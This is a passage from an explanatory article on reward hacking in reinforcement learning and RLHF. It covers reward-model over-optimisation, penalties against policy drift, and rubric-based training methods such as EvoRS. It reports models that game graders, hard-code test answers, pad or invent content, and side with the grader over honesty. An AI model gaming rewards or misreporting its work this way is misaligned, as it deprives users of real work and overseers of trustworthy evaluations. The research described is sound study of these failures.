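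Like potential-based shaping, the method can't correct a faulty task reward. In Boat Race, it would stop an exploration bonus from distracting the agent, but it wouldn't add any incentive to complete laps instead of shuttling.

### Can training reinforce what the agent never tries?

Most of the mathematics of reinforcement learning describes the policy that earns the most reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this policy is a poor guide to what a trained agent will do. His argument concerns algorithms such as PPO, in which reward makes the agent more likely to repeat the kind of thinking and acting that came before it but doesn't give the agent the goal of obtaining reward.

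Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself. Turner argues that by then, training has given it many habits involving rubbish and none involving the button, so it has no particular reason to press it.

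Some theorems guarantee that an agent will learn the policy that earns the most reward, but they generally require it to try every action in every situation many times. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Even harmless behaviour can be too rare to learn. For example, an agent acting at random would almost never find a particular sequence of 20 moves.

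Much of the debate that followed was about exploration. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that an agent that chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward will tend to outperform one that just tries to complete the task. He argued that training should therefore favour the reward-seeking agent, unless reward and task completion match perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes countered that an agent might come to care about the task first and then deliberately avoid experiences that would change this. Richard Ngo added that limited exploration could have the same effect without deliberate avoidance.

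Wei Dai suggested that a curious agent might notice its reward signal and wonder whether to pursue it, and that training could then push it towards doing so. Quintin Pope replied that training can't push an agent towards an option it has never explored. Oliver Sourbut largely agreed for the simplest algorithms, with the important exception that reinforcing one behaviour can make a similar, untried behaviour more likely. He also doubted that these algorithms would matter most, since some of the most successful systems plan ahead. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

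Turner later dropped part of his case. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he says he had expected agents to form their habits before they knew anything about reward. But language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that training can strengthen. He still maintains that most reported reward hacking, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program, is a search for unintended solutions to the task rather than a pursuit of the reward signal.

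An experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in training, shows how far the effects of reinforcement can extend beyond the rewarded behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader preferred one way of writing a loop in code, and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred a different way. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' code showed how far the model sided with the grader.

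This difference tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the differences between pairs of other authorities stayed small. In a test where the model had to break a promise to complete its task, the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The documents had changed the models' behaviour without any new rewards. Training seems to have strengthened a general tendency to satisfy the grader, which then carried over to new preferences, much as Sourbut's exception allows. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses it for another purpose, so the result doesn't settle Turner's main claim.

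The gridworld results support the more modest part of his argument, that training depends on what the agent happens to try. Island Navigation is the clearest case, because most of the models learned to drown even though a much better reward was available. Boat Race is less informative, because an agent that pursued only observed reward would also have little reason to stop shuttling. Neither environment can show whether a model is pursuing reward, arrow tiles or something else. The laps by Qwen3-235B-Thinking show that a language model can find the intended behaviour without training on the task. But that model is far larger than the ones Çağatan and Zhao trained, and they didn't test what would happen if training started from a model that already did laps.

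## Why do learned rewards go wrong as the policy moves away from their training data?

From the first step of training, the reward in Boat Race favored shuttling back and forth. But a learned reward can start accurate for nearly everything the policy does and become less accurate as training changes the policy. This matters most for chatbots, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. Their designers usually train a second network, the reward model, on people's judgements of answers from an early version of the policy.

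### Learning a reward from comparisons

It is easier to say which of two attempts is better than to give each a consistent score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore asked people to compare pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long. They fitted a reward r̂ to the choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in score into a probability:

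$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(A)-\hat r(B))}}$$

If A scores 1 point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. If A scores 3 points more, the prediction is 95%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every score would not change them.

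Developers use the same method for language models. They start with a model that has learned to imitate good answers, sample pairs of answers from it, and ask people to choose the better answer in each pair. They train a reward model on these choices, freeze it, and use reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gives the policy's answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

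Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the frozen reward model is generally the right one only for the first policy update. A network usually can't reproduce human judgement everywhere, so training finds the parameters that best fit the starting policy's answers. After one update, the policy gives slightly different answers, and different parameters would fit those best. More comparisons of the old answers don't solve this, because even unlimited data would produce a reward model fitted to the old policy's answers.

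Suppose answers improve with length up to 200 words and then get worse. The starting policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words, so a reward model that adds a point for every 50 words predicts well which answers people prefer. As the policy learns to write longer answers, they improve until they reach 200 words. After that, each extra sentence lowers the quality but still raises the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example of this problem and mentions that some of the trained policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better.

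### An early case in Pong

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, so the reward model was trained on the agent's latest behaviour. When they used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the agent did poorly. In the video game *Pong*, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

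One explanation is that the distribution of states the agent visits changes during training, and the reward model has captured only part of the true reward. For example, a beginner at Pong loses most points, so clips of its play probably contain many examples of what to avoid and few of how to win.

When Christiano and colleagues did keep collecting comparisons, agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 artificial comparisons did slightly better on a set of simulated robots than agents trained on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Giving that credit can speed up learning, but it also confuses means with ends, which Marklund and colleagues warn about.

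### Quality rises, then falls

Tracking true quality throughout training takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

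They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new policy gives, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer is under the new policy than under the starting one, and then averages over answers. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

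The starting policy's score is defined as zero. The α term drives the early gains, and the β term eventually reverses them. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score is 2.6 at *d* = 5, peaks at 3.1 near *d* = 10, and returns to zero at *d* = 28. The proxy score keeps rising, so the gold score's peak doesn't show on the training chart.

A simpler kind of optimisation samples *n* answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score follows *d*(α − β*d*), which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it with *n* up to 60,000.

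Larger proxies delayed the fall in the gold score. More comparisons helped too, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Policy size made little difference: the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was about the same. Gao and colleagues compared only those two sizes, though. Pan and colleagues found that bigger networks led to worse outcomes under five of their nine flawed rewards, so the effect of capability seems to depend on the reward.

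Noise in the reward model could explain why true quality improves less than the proxy score suggests, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Choosing high-scoring answers then selects equally for quality and noise. An answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better, and a higher score never predicts lower quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as very long ones.

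### How general is the curve?

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. A parabola in *d* fitted about as well, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact shape.

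Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the average gain over the starting policy satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

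where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The limit from the data has a simple explanation. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, about 2*pM* of them relevant, and the best of *N* draws from a bell curve is on average no more than σ√(2 log *N*) above the mean. Moving the policy further than the data can support brings no additional gain.

This means extra data helps surprisingly little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log *M*) by only 1.4. In experiments over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score for the smallest proxy, compared with 57.1% for *M* itself. But log *M* explained 99.0%, so the experiments can't tell which of the two logarithmic forms is right. The theorem can explain a plateau in the gold score but not a fall, because it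 only puts an upper limit on the gain.

A gold reward model only stands in for human judgment. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised the policy against one model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's. This check would still miss mistakes that both models share.

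Lambert concludes that over-optimisation is unavoidable in RLHF, but it may not appear in every run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model on questions with known answers, using another model's estimate that an answer was correct as the reward. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign that the policy was learning to inflate it. However, the run was short, and questions with one right answer are an easier case than general helpfulness. Although the reward stayed close to the policy's true accuracy, 57% of the groups of eight answers left the policy almost nothing to learn from, because the answers were all right or all wrong.

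Most developers try to limit the drift by subtracting from the reward a penalty for the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this helped no more than stopping training early, because the penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the start. They warn that the result may depend on their settings, and Lambert says a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance.

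### A penalty on where the policy goes

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for penalising a different kind of change. For a chatbot, the base policy π<sub>0</sub> in their test for reward hacking is the language model before reinforcement learning. The test requires a positive correlation *r* between the proxy R̃ and the true reward R over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\right] > 0$$

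The σ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Hacking means that J(π, R) < J(π<sub>0</sub>, R) for a policy π optimised for the proxy. The definition does not limit the proxy's errors in situations the base policy never reaches. It also fits reward models well, because a model that accurately predicts choices between the base policy's answers should correlate with the true reward on those answers.

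Their remedy is to maximise

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It is the ratio of how often the new policy and the base policy visit each state and action, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty based on this divergence from the proxy reward. They prove that if a policy scores higher on the resulting objective than the base policy does, it also earns more true reward. A better proxy needs a smaller penalty because it has a higher *r*, the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy.

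In the warehouse example, suppose half of the robot's ordinary steps are worth 2 points and half are worth nothing. The base policy spends 0.1% of its time in the corner with the faulty scanner, where the proxy gives 5 points for steps that are worth nothing. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is about 0.99, which looks excellent, and λ is about 0.16. Moving one percentage point of the robot's time from ordinary work to the corner raises the proxy reward by 0.04 per step and the penalty by 0.05, so the robot no longer gains by going there. Moving the same amount of time from worthless steps to useful ones raises the proxy reward by 0.02 and the penalty by only 0.003.

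The divergence penalty for visiting the corner is large because the base policy hardly ever goes there. If the robot spends 30% of its time in the corner, it is there 300 times as often as under the base policy. The χ² divergence uses this ratio directly, whereas the KL divergence uses its natural logarithm, which is only 5.7.

The usual KL penalty also compares only the actions that the two policies choose in each situation. In a simulation of a diabetic patient, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, which eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the visitation distribution would count those glucose levels directly. For a chatbot that gives a single answer to each question, the two comparisons are equivalent.

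Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five settings. One was a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which makes every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
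| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the one it started from. The χ² penalty prevented this in all five settings. It recovered most of the possible gain in the traffic and glucose tasks, but little of it in the pandemic task. For the chatbot, it was only slightly better than the KL penalty. The chatbot's "true" reward was a larger reward model, which the researchers didn't train on because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

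These figures use the penalty strength that worked best for each method, which is hard to choose without seeing the true reward. The formula for λ requires *r*, which also depends on the true reward. The theorem also covers only policies that only do things the base policy sometimes does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) criticises the method for relying on one particular proxy. Its method instead trains the policy against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The paper reports better worst-case results, but its method also requires a value for *r*.

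### Why a low test error isn't enough

A more accurate reward model could, in principle, remove the need for a penalty. Fluri and colleagues prove that if the training data give every state-action pair some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But the required error depends on the probability of the rarest pair, and in a realistic task that makes it impractically small.

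For any fixed level of average error, there are data distributions on which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a bad policy. The proof needs only a policy that performs badly and whose behaviour is rare in the data. The reward model in the proof is correct everywhere except on that behaviour, which it rates above everything else. This mistake barely affects the average error, but optimising against the reward model produces the bad policy.

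Fluri and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives harmful answers to dangerous requests, with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose such answers make up 1 in 10,000 of the training data, true rewards run from 0 to 1, and the reward model gives these answers 1.1 when their true reward is 0. If the model is right about everything else, its average error is 0.00011, so it passes a test that allows 0.001. But a policy that maximises this reward will always answer dangerous requests this way, because no other answer scores above 1.

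Adding more emoji answers to the data doesn't cover the many other odd styles. If a harmful answer can take any of 10,000 distinct styles, at least one style makes up at most 1/10,000 of the data, however the designer collects it. So no data distribution is safe if the allowed error is 0.001.

A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the starting policy gives a certain harmful answer once in a million times. Always giving that answer incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log(1,000,000), or about 1.4 points. If the reward model overrates the answer by 3 points, the extra reward exceeds the penalty, yet the mistake adds only 0.000003 to the average error on the starting policy's answers. The rarer an answer is, the less its error adds to that average, while the penalty for choosing it grows only slowly. This is compatible with Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem,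 which uses a penalty that grows much faster and rules out only results worse than the starting policy.

These results all describe the worst case. They show that a harmful reward model with a low test error exists, but they don't show that training is likely to produce it. Fluri and colleagues expect neural networks to do better than the worst case in practice, and describe their results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use.

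### Training a new policy on an old reward

A reward model's mistakes can also be hidden by the policy that helped produce its training data. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues trained a policy and a reward model together, as Christiano and colleagues had done. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. If the reward model had learned the task, the new policy should have done about as well as the original.

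In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the new policy often did much worse than the original. The researchers varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how long it trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Training the original policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse.

They suggest that this happened because a policy that trains for longer soon performs well, so nearly all its comparisons are between good attempts. The reward model learns to tell good running from slightly better running, but it gets few examples of the progress from falling over to running, which is where a beginner needs guidance. The policies unfamiliar to this reward model are therefore the unskilled ones. Booth and colleagues found something similar with handwritten rewards, which people had often fitted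 to one particular learner.

In a grid world with two rooms, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely left that room, so the data included little from the outer room, and some reward networks gave the outer room high rewards by accident. New policies trained on a single network's reward had widely varying returns, many of them near zero. When the researchers averaged the rewards of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Accidental high rewards differ between networks, so averaging shrinks them.

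Averaging made almost no difference to the original policy, so testing only that policy would not have revealed the problem. But the experiments used simple tasks and artificial comparisons, and training the original policy for longer had no clear effect in the grid worlds. McKinney and colleagues caution that the same remedies may not work on larger problems.

### Letting the reward model read the policy's internal states

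An obvious response to drift is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. This is expensive, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) still reports some over-optimisation after four rounds. Huang and colleagues propose a cheaper method, R2M (Real-Time Aligned Reward Model), which needs no new human labels.

An ordinary reward model's only input is the text of an answer. R2M adds the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers its last layer computes as it processes the text. Huang and colleagues chose hidden states because, in the deeper layers, they were more alike for two answers with the same preference label than for two with different labels. Hidden states also change as the policy changes, so they may carry information about how it has drifted.

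A small added network, a cross-attention module, picks out the relevant parts of the hidden states and combines them with the reward model's own summary of the answer. At first the reward depends almost entirely on that summary, but it depends more on the hidden states as training goes on.

After each policy update, R2M uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer in each group over the lowest-scoring one. A second term in the training objective spreads out the scores within a group, because they become nearly identical late in training. Only the added module and the final scoring layer change, so the training takes little compute.

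The table compares R2M with the same reinforcement learning method using a frozen reward model, and with a version that updates only the scoring layer and doesn't use hidden states. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a chatbot's answers to a reference model's, here corrected for length. TL;DR tests how well a model summarises forum posts. All figures are win rates in per cent.

| Policy and test | Before | Frozen reward model | Scoring layer only | R2M |
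|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 22.9 | 28.4 | 31.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 23.2 | 24.8 |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | 42.3 | 75.3 | 66.9 | 81.6 |

On MT-Bench, another chatbot test, the gains over the frozen model were small, from 7.1 to 7.3 for Llama and from 6.4 to 6.7 for Qwen. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama run and to 77.4% in the Qwen run.

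The hidden states helped only after the added module was trained. Without that training, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.4%, about the same as with random noise in place of the hidden states (25.4%) and below the 28.4% for an ordinary frozen reward model.

It is less clear that R2M works by correcting for drift. The error bound that Huang and colleagues prove for R2M is smaller than the one for an ordinary reward model, but the part that grows with the policy's shift is the same in both. The new training pairs also come from the reward model's own scores. If the model already overrates long answers, it will label the longest answer the winner, and training on that label will reinforce the bias. Huang and colleagues point out that policies trained with R2M moved further from their starting point in KL divergence and still won more often. Less over-optimisation could explain this, but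 so could a reward model that was more accurate from early in training.

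## What happens when a language model is trained against a fixed rubric?

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an answer. A person or a language model writes one for each question, and another language model, the grader, checks each answer against it. Developers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, research reports and fiction, where no program can check whether an answer is right. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, whose standards are hidden in its learned weights. But a rubric is still a proxy, and a policy can improve beyond what it measures or learn to exploit it.

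### From criteria to training

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol is safe to take. The rubric gives 5 points for stating the daily limit, 3 for warning about other medicines that contain the drug, and 2 for explaining when to see a doctor. An answer that leaves out only the warning earns 7 of the 10 points, so its reward is 0.7. In general, if criterion *k* has weight w<sub>k</sub> and the grader's verdict g<sub>k</sub> is 1 for met and 0 for not met, the reward is

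$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Some rubrics also list faults and give points for avoiding them.

The policy usually learns from these rewards through GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced as a variant of PPO that needs less memory. It replaces PPO's critic with a comparison among several answers to the same question. The advantage of answer *i*, which determines how strongly training reinforces it or, if negative, discourages it, is

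$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the answer's reward, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

### When every answer scores 0.9

The division by the standard deviation matters a great deal once the rewards bunch together.

| Rewards for four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | −1.45, −0.29, +0.48, +1.26 |
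| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

The policy gets a clear signal about which answers to imitate from the well-spread rewards and no signal from the tied ones. When the rewards are 0.90 and 0.91, the better answer leads by only 0.01 but receives a larger advantage than the best answer in the well-spread group, which leads by 0.2.

A grader could easily give the same answer 0.90 once and 0.91 the next time, and GRPO would then reinforce whatever was in the answer that happened to score higher. Such random errors slow learning but tend to cancel out over many groups. A slight but consistent preference, such as for answers with headings, does not cancel out, and GRPO magnifies it by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Lambert describes the same bias from this division on questions with right and wrong answers, where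 GRPO produces larger advantages in groups whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

Li and colleagues measured saturation in a writing model trained on fixed rubrics, with a separate rubric for each question. They scored the model's answers before training and after 120 steps. With a checklist of met and unmet criteria, the average score rose from 0.88 to 0.95, and the share of groups in which every answer scored the same rose from 18.8% to 53.1%. But when the grader rated each criterion on a continuous scale, the share of tied groups fell from 50.0% to 34.4%, even though the average score also rose. A policy can therefore saturate one way of scoring while another still separates its answers. (The percentages suggest a sample of only about 32 groups.)

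### How a policy exploits fixed criteria

Rewards that still vary may favour the wrong answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons: the grader may credit an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

To study the grader's mistakes, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on medical and science questions. In each field, one run used a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a more accurate one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models then applied the same rubrics to the trained policies' answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

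With the cheap grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the better grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of science criteria. The comparison is loose because these figures cover all criteria, not just new credits. Still, most of the later gains were false even though the error rate before training was fairly modest.

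The errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the grader gave credit for a whole criterion when the answer met only part of it, as it would if the answer gave a daily limit but left out a required warning. In 35%, it treated something the answer only implied as if it had been stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related point in place of the required one. These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders, although the cheaper one made about seven times as many errors. The policy seems to have learned to trigger the same kinds of grading error more often, rather than new kinds.

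A better grader did not solve the second problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, three judge models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

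A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to being correct or avoiding faults. Listing facts that belong in an answer about paracetamol is much easier than listing every way the answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the "contains" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share it met for correctness and faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew longer and included more false claims.

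Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, and they trained each configuration only once. Judges without a rubric can also be wrong, for instance by undervaluing a long but thorough medical answer. The same model kept improving on HealthBench, a separate medical test, but about 76% of that test's own weight is for things an answer should contain, so the improvement is poor evidence against a decline in overall quality.

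*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubric before training. Another approach is to drop a random subset of criteria at every step, so the rubric varies from step to step. The methods below go further and revise the reward as the policy changes.

### Adding criteria from current answers

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to search for sources and write long research reports. Before training, another model searches the web for each question and uses the results to write initial criteria. These criteria stay in use throughout training. At every step, the rubric-writing model also compares the policy's latest answers and adds new criteria. Positive ones reward useful material that the existing rubric misses, and negative ones penalise bad habits. For example, a new criterion could penalise a policy that copies passages word for word from its sources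 to score well on citation accuracy.

To keep the list short, the method deletes any added criterion on which all answers score the same, then keeps those of the rest with the widest spread of scores. This directly addresses saturation, but the criteria it keeps may not be the most important ones.

Training with only the initial criteria lowered the average score on three tests by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. In a separate comparison of fixed rubrics over 500 steps, initial criteria based on a web search gave an average score of 56.7 on four tests, while criteria written without a search gave 55.6. A single general rubric for all questions gave 54.8, almost the same as the 54.7 before training. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward during training did not always mean better test results.

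### Revising the whole reward every five steps

Li and colleagues argue that new criteria are not always enough, because the way the grader turns its findings into a number can also fail. They tested several scoring methods on 20 pieces of writing with problems such as invented authorities. The average score was 0.96 with a checklist, 0.71 with a continuous quality score, and 0.42 with a method that starts from full marks and deducts points for each flaw.

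Their system, EvoRS, therefore represents the whole reward as a graph. Some nodes score an answer, each with its own criteria and scoring method, and others combine the scores into one number. In a writing run, for example, the graph came to include a "guard" that looked for artificial or unfinished text:

$$r = h_{\text{quality}} \times h_{\text{guard}}$$

The guard's score never exceeds 1, so it can lower the reward but never raise it. An answer with a quality score of 0.8 and a guard score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.4.

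Every five training steps, an agent built on GPT-5.4 considers changing the graph:

1. It examines recent answers and the scores from each node, looking for failures of validity, coverage or informativeness. If it finds no clear problem, it leaves the graph alone.
2. It proposes several small edits, such as rewording a criterion, adding a penalty or changing a weight.
3. The current graph and every candidate score the same recent answers. By default these come from 12 groups: three with low scores, three with high scores, three with widely varying scores and three picked at random.
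4. The system rejects any candidate that fails to run, makes the reward less reliable or leaves too little spread. From the rest, it adopts the one that best fixes the problem without harming the scores of good answers. If none is better than the current graph, nothing changes.

The writing run began with a single scoring node. At step 5, the agent added a node that writes criteria for each question. By step 15, answers with unfilled placeholders and visible word-count tags were still getting high rewards, so the agent added the guard. At step 50, it proposed a harsher penalty for padding. The system rejected this change because the test on recent answers showed that it would bring the scores too close together.

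The test shows how a candidate would score answers the policy has already written, but not how the policy will behave once it starts training on the new reward.

### How well did EvoRS work?

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, for 120 steps on either writing or roleplay. Every method used Qwen3.5-27B as its grader. In the table, quality is out of 100. The hacking rate for writing is the share of answers with faults such as invented statistics or claims to have met the word limit. For roleplay, it is the rate of dramatic padding per turn.

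| Reward used in training | Writing quality | Writing hacking | Roleplay quality | Roleplay hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed rubric for the whole task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubric for each question | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Criteria added from current answers | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Criteria chosen for each pair of answers | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
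| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

Training against fixed rubrics improved writing slightly but nearly doubled the hacking rate. Every method except EvoRS left the model worse at roleplay than before training. EvoRS had a small lead in writing over training with a separate fixed rubric for each question, winning on 502 test items and losing on 463. In roleplay, it won 145 of 194 comparisons with the same method.

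Language models did nearly all the judging. Three scored quality, and each ranked EvoRS first on both tasks. Another labelled reward hacking, using categories fixed in advance. In a check of 60 outputs, the majority judgement of human reviewers matched the labels from two such models about 90% of the time. Different models can favour the same kinds of output, so a simple count of repetition is useful extra evidence. In the roleplay dialogues, 7.0% of the starting model's sentences were repeats, compared with 15.8% after training on fixed rubrics for each question and 1.1% after EvoRS.

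The comparison also favored EvoRS because its revisions came from GPT-5.4, while the methods that adapt only their criteria used Qwen3.5-27B. But the stronger model alone doesn't explain the lead, because roleplay quality was only 61.2 when Li and colleagues restricted the GPT-5.4 agent to changing criteria. With a larger policy, Qwen3-8B, roleplay improved by 1.8 points over the starting model, compared with 4.8 for the smaller policy.

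The method of adding criteria from current answers comes from *DR Tulu*, where it did much better. Here, new criteria came from the policy's answers without a web search, and training lasted 120 steps instead of the 2,500 in one *DR Tulu* comparison. Either difference could explain the weaker result.

### Would the final reward have worked from the start?

Li and colleagues also trained a new policy on the final EvoRS graph, which they kept fixed from the first step. The policy scored 60.6 on roleplay quality, 5.1 points lower than with EvoRS and slightly below the starting model. In writing, it scored 0.7 points lower than with EvoRS. This suggests that EvoRS does not work simply by finding a better reward, since the new policy should then have done at least as well.

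The result is fairly good evidence that a reward revised to suit one policy may not suit another. McKinney and colleagues found the same problem with reward models, which often failed to train a new policy from scratch. The final graph may penalise behaviours that a new policy hasn't developed yet, or lack guidance that helped the original policy earlier in training.

Li and colleagues conclude that even a comprehensive fixed reward can't remain reliable in open-ended tasks. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it tested only one fixed reward per task, and nobody had designed those rewards to work from the start of training. It also doesn't show that the reward has to respond to the policy. A planned sequence of rewards that starts simple and becomes stricter might do just as well. Training a new policy on the recorded sequence of graphs, with each change made at the same step as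 before, would help separate these explanations.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. Roleplay quality fell by about 3 points when the researchers removed the agent's memory of earlier revisions, and by about as much when they removed the comparison of candidates. They estimated uncertainty mainly by resampling test items, not by repeating the training, so some of these differences could be ordinary variation between runs. Using the final graph from the start had mixed effects on hacking, raising the rate in roleplay from 5.3% to 7.2% but lowering it in writing from 6.5% to 5.4%.

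### Deciding when to revise the rubric

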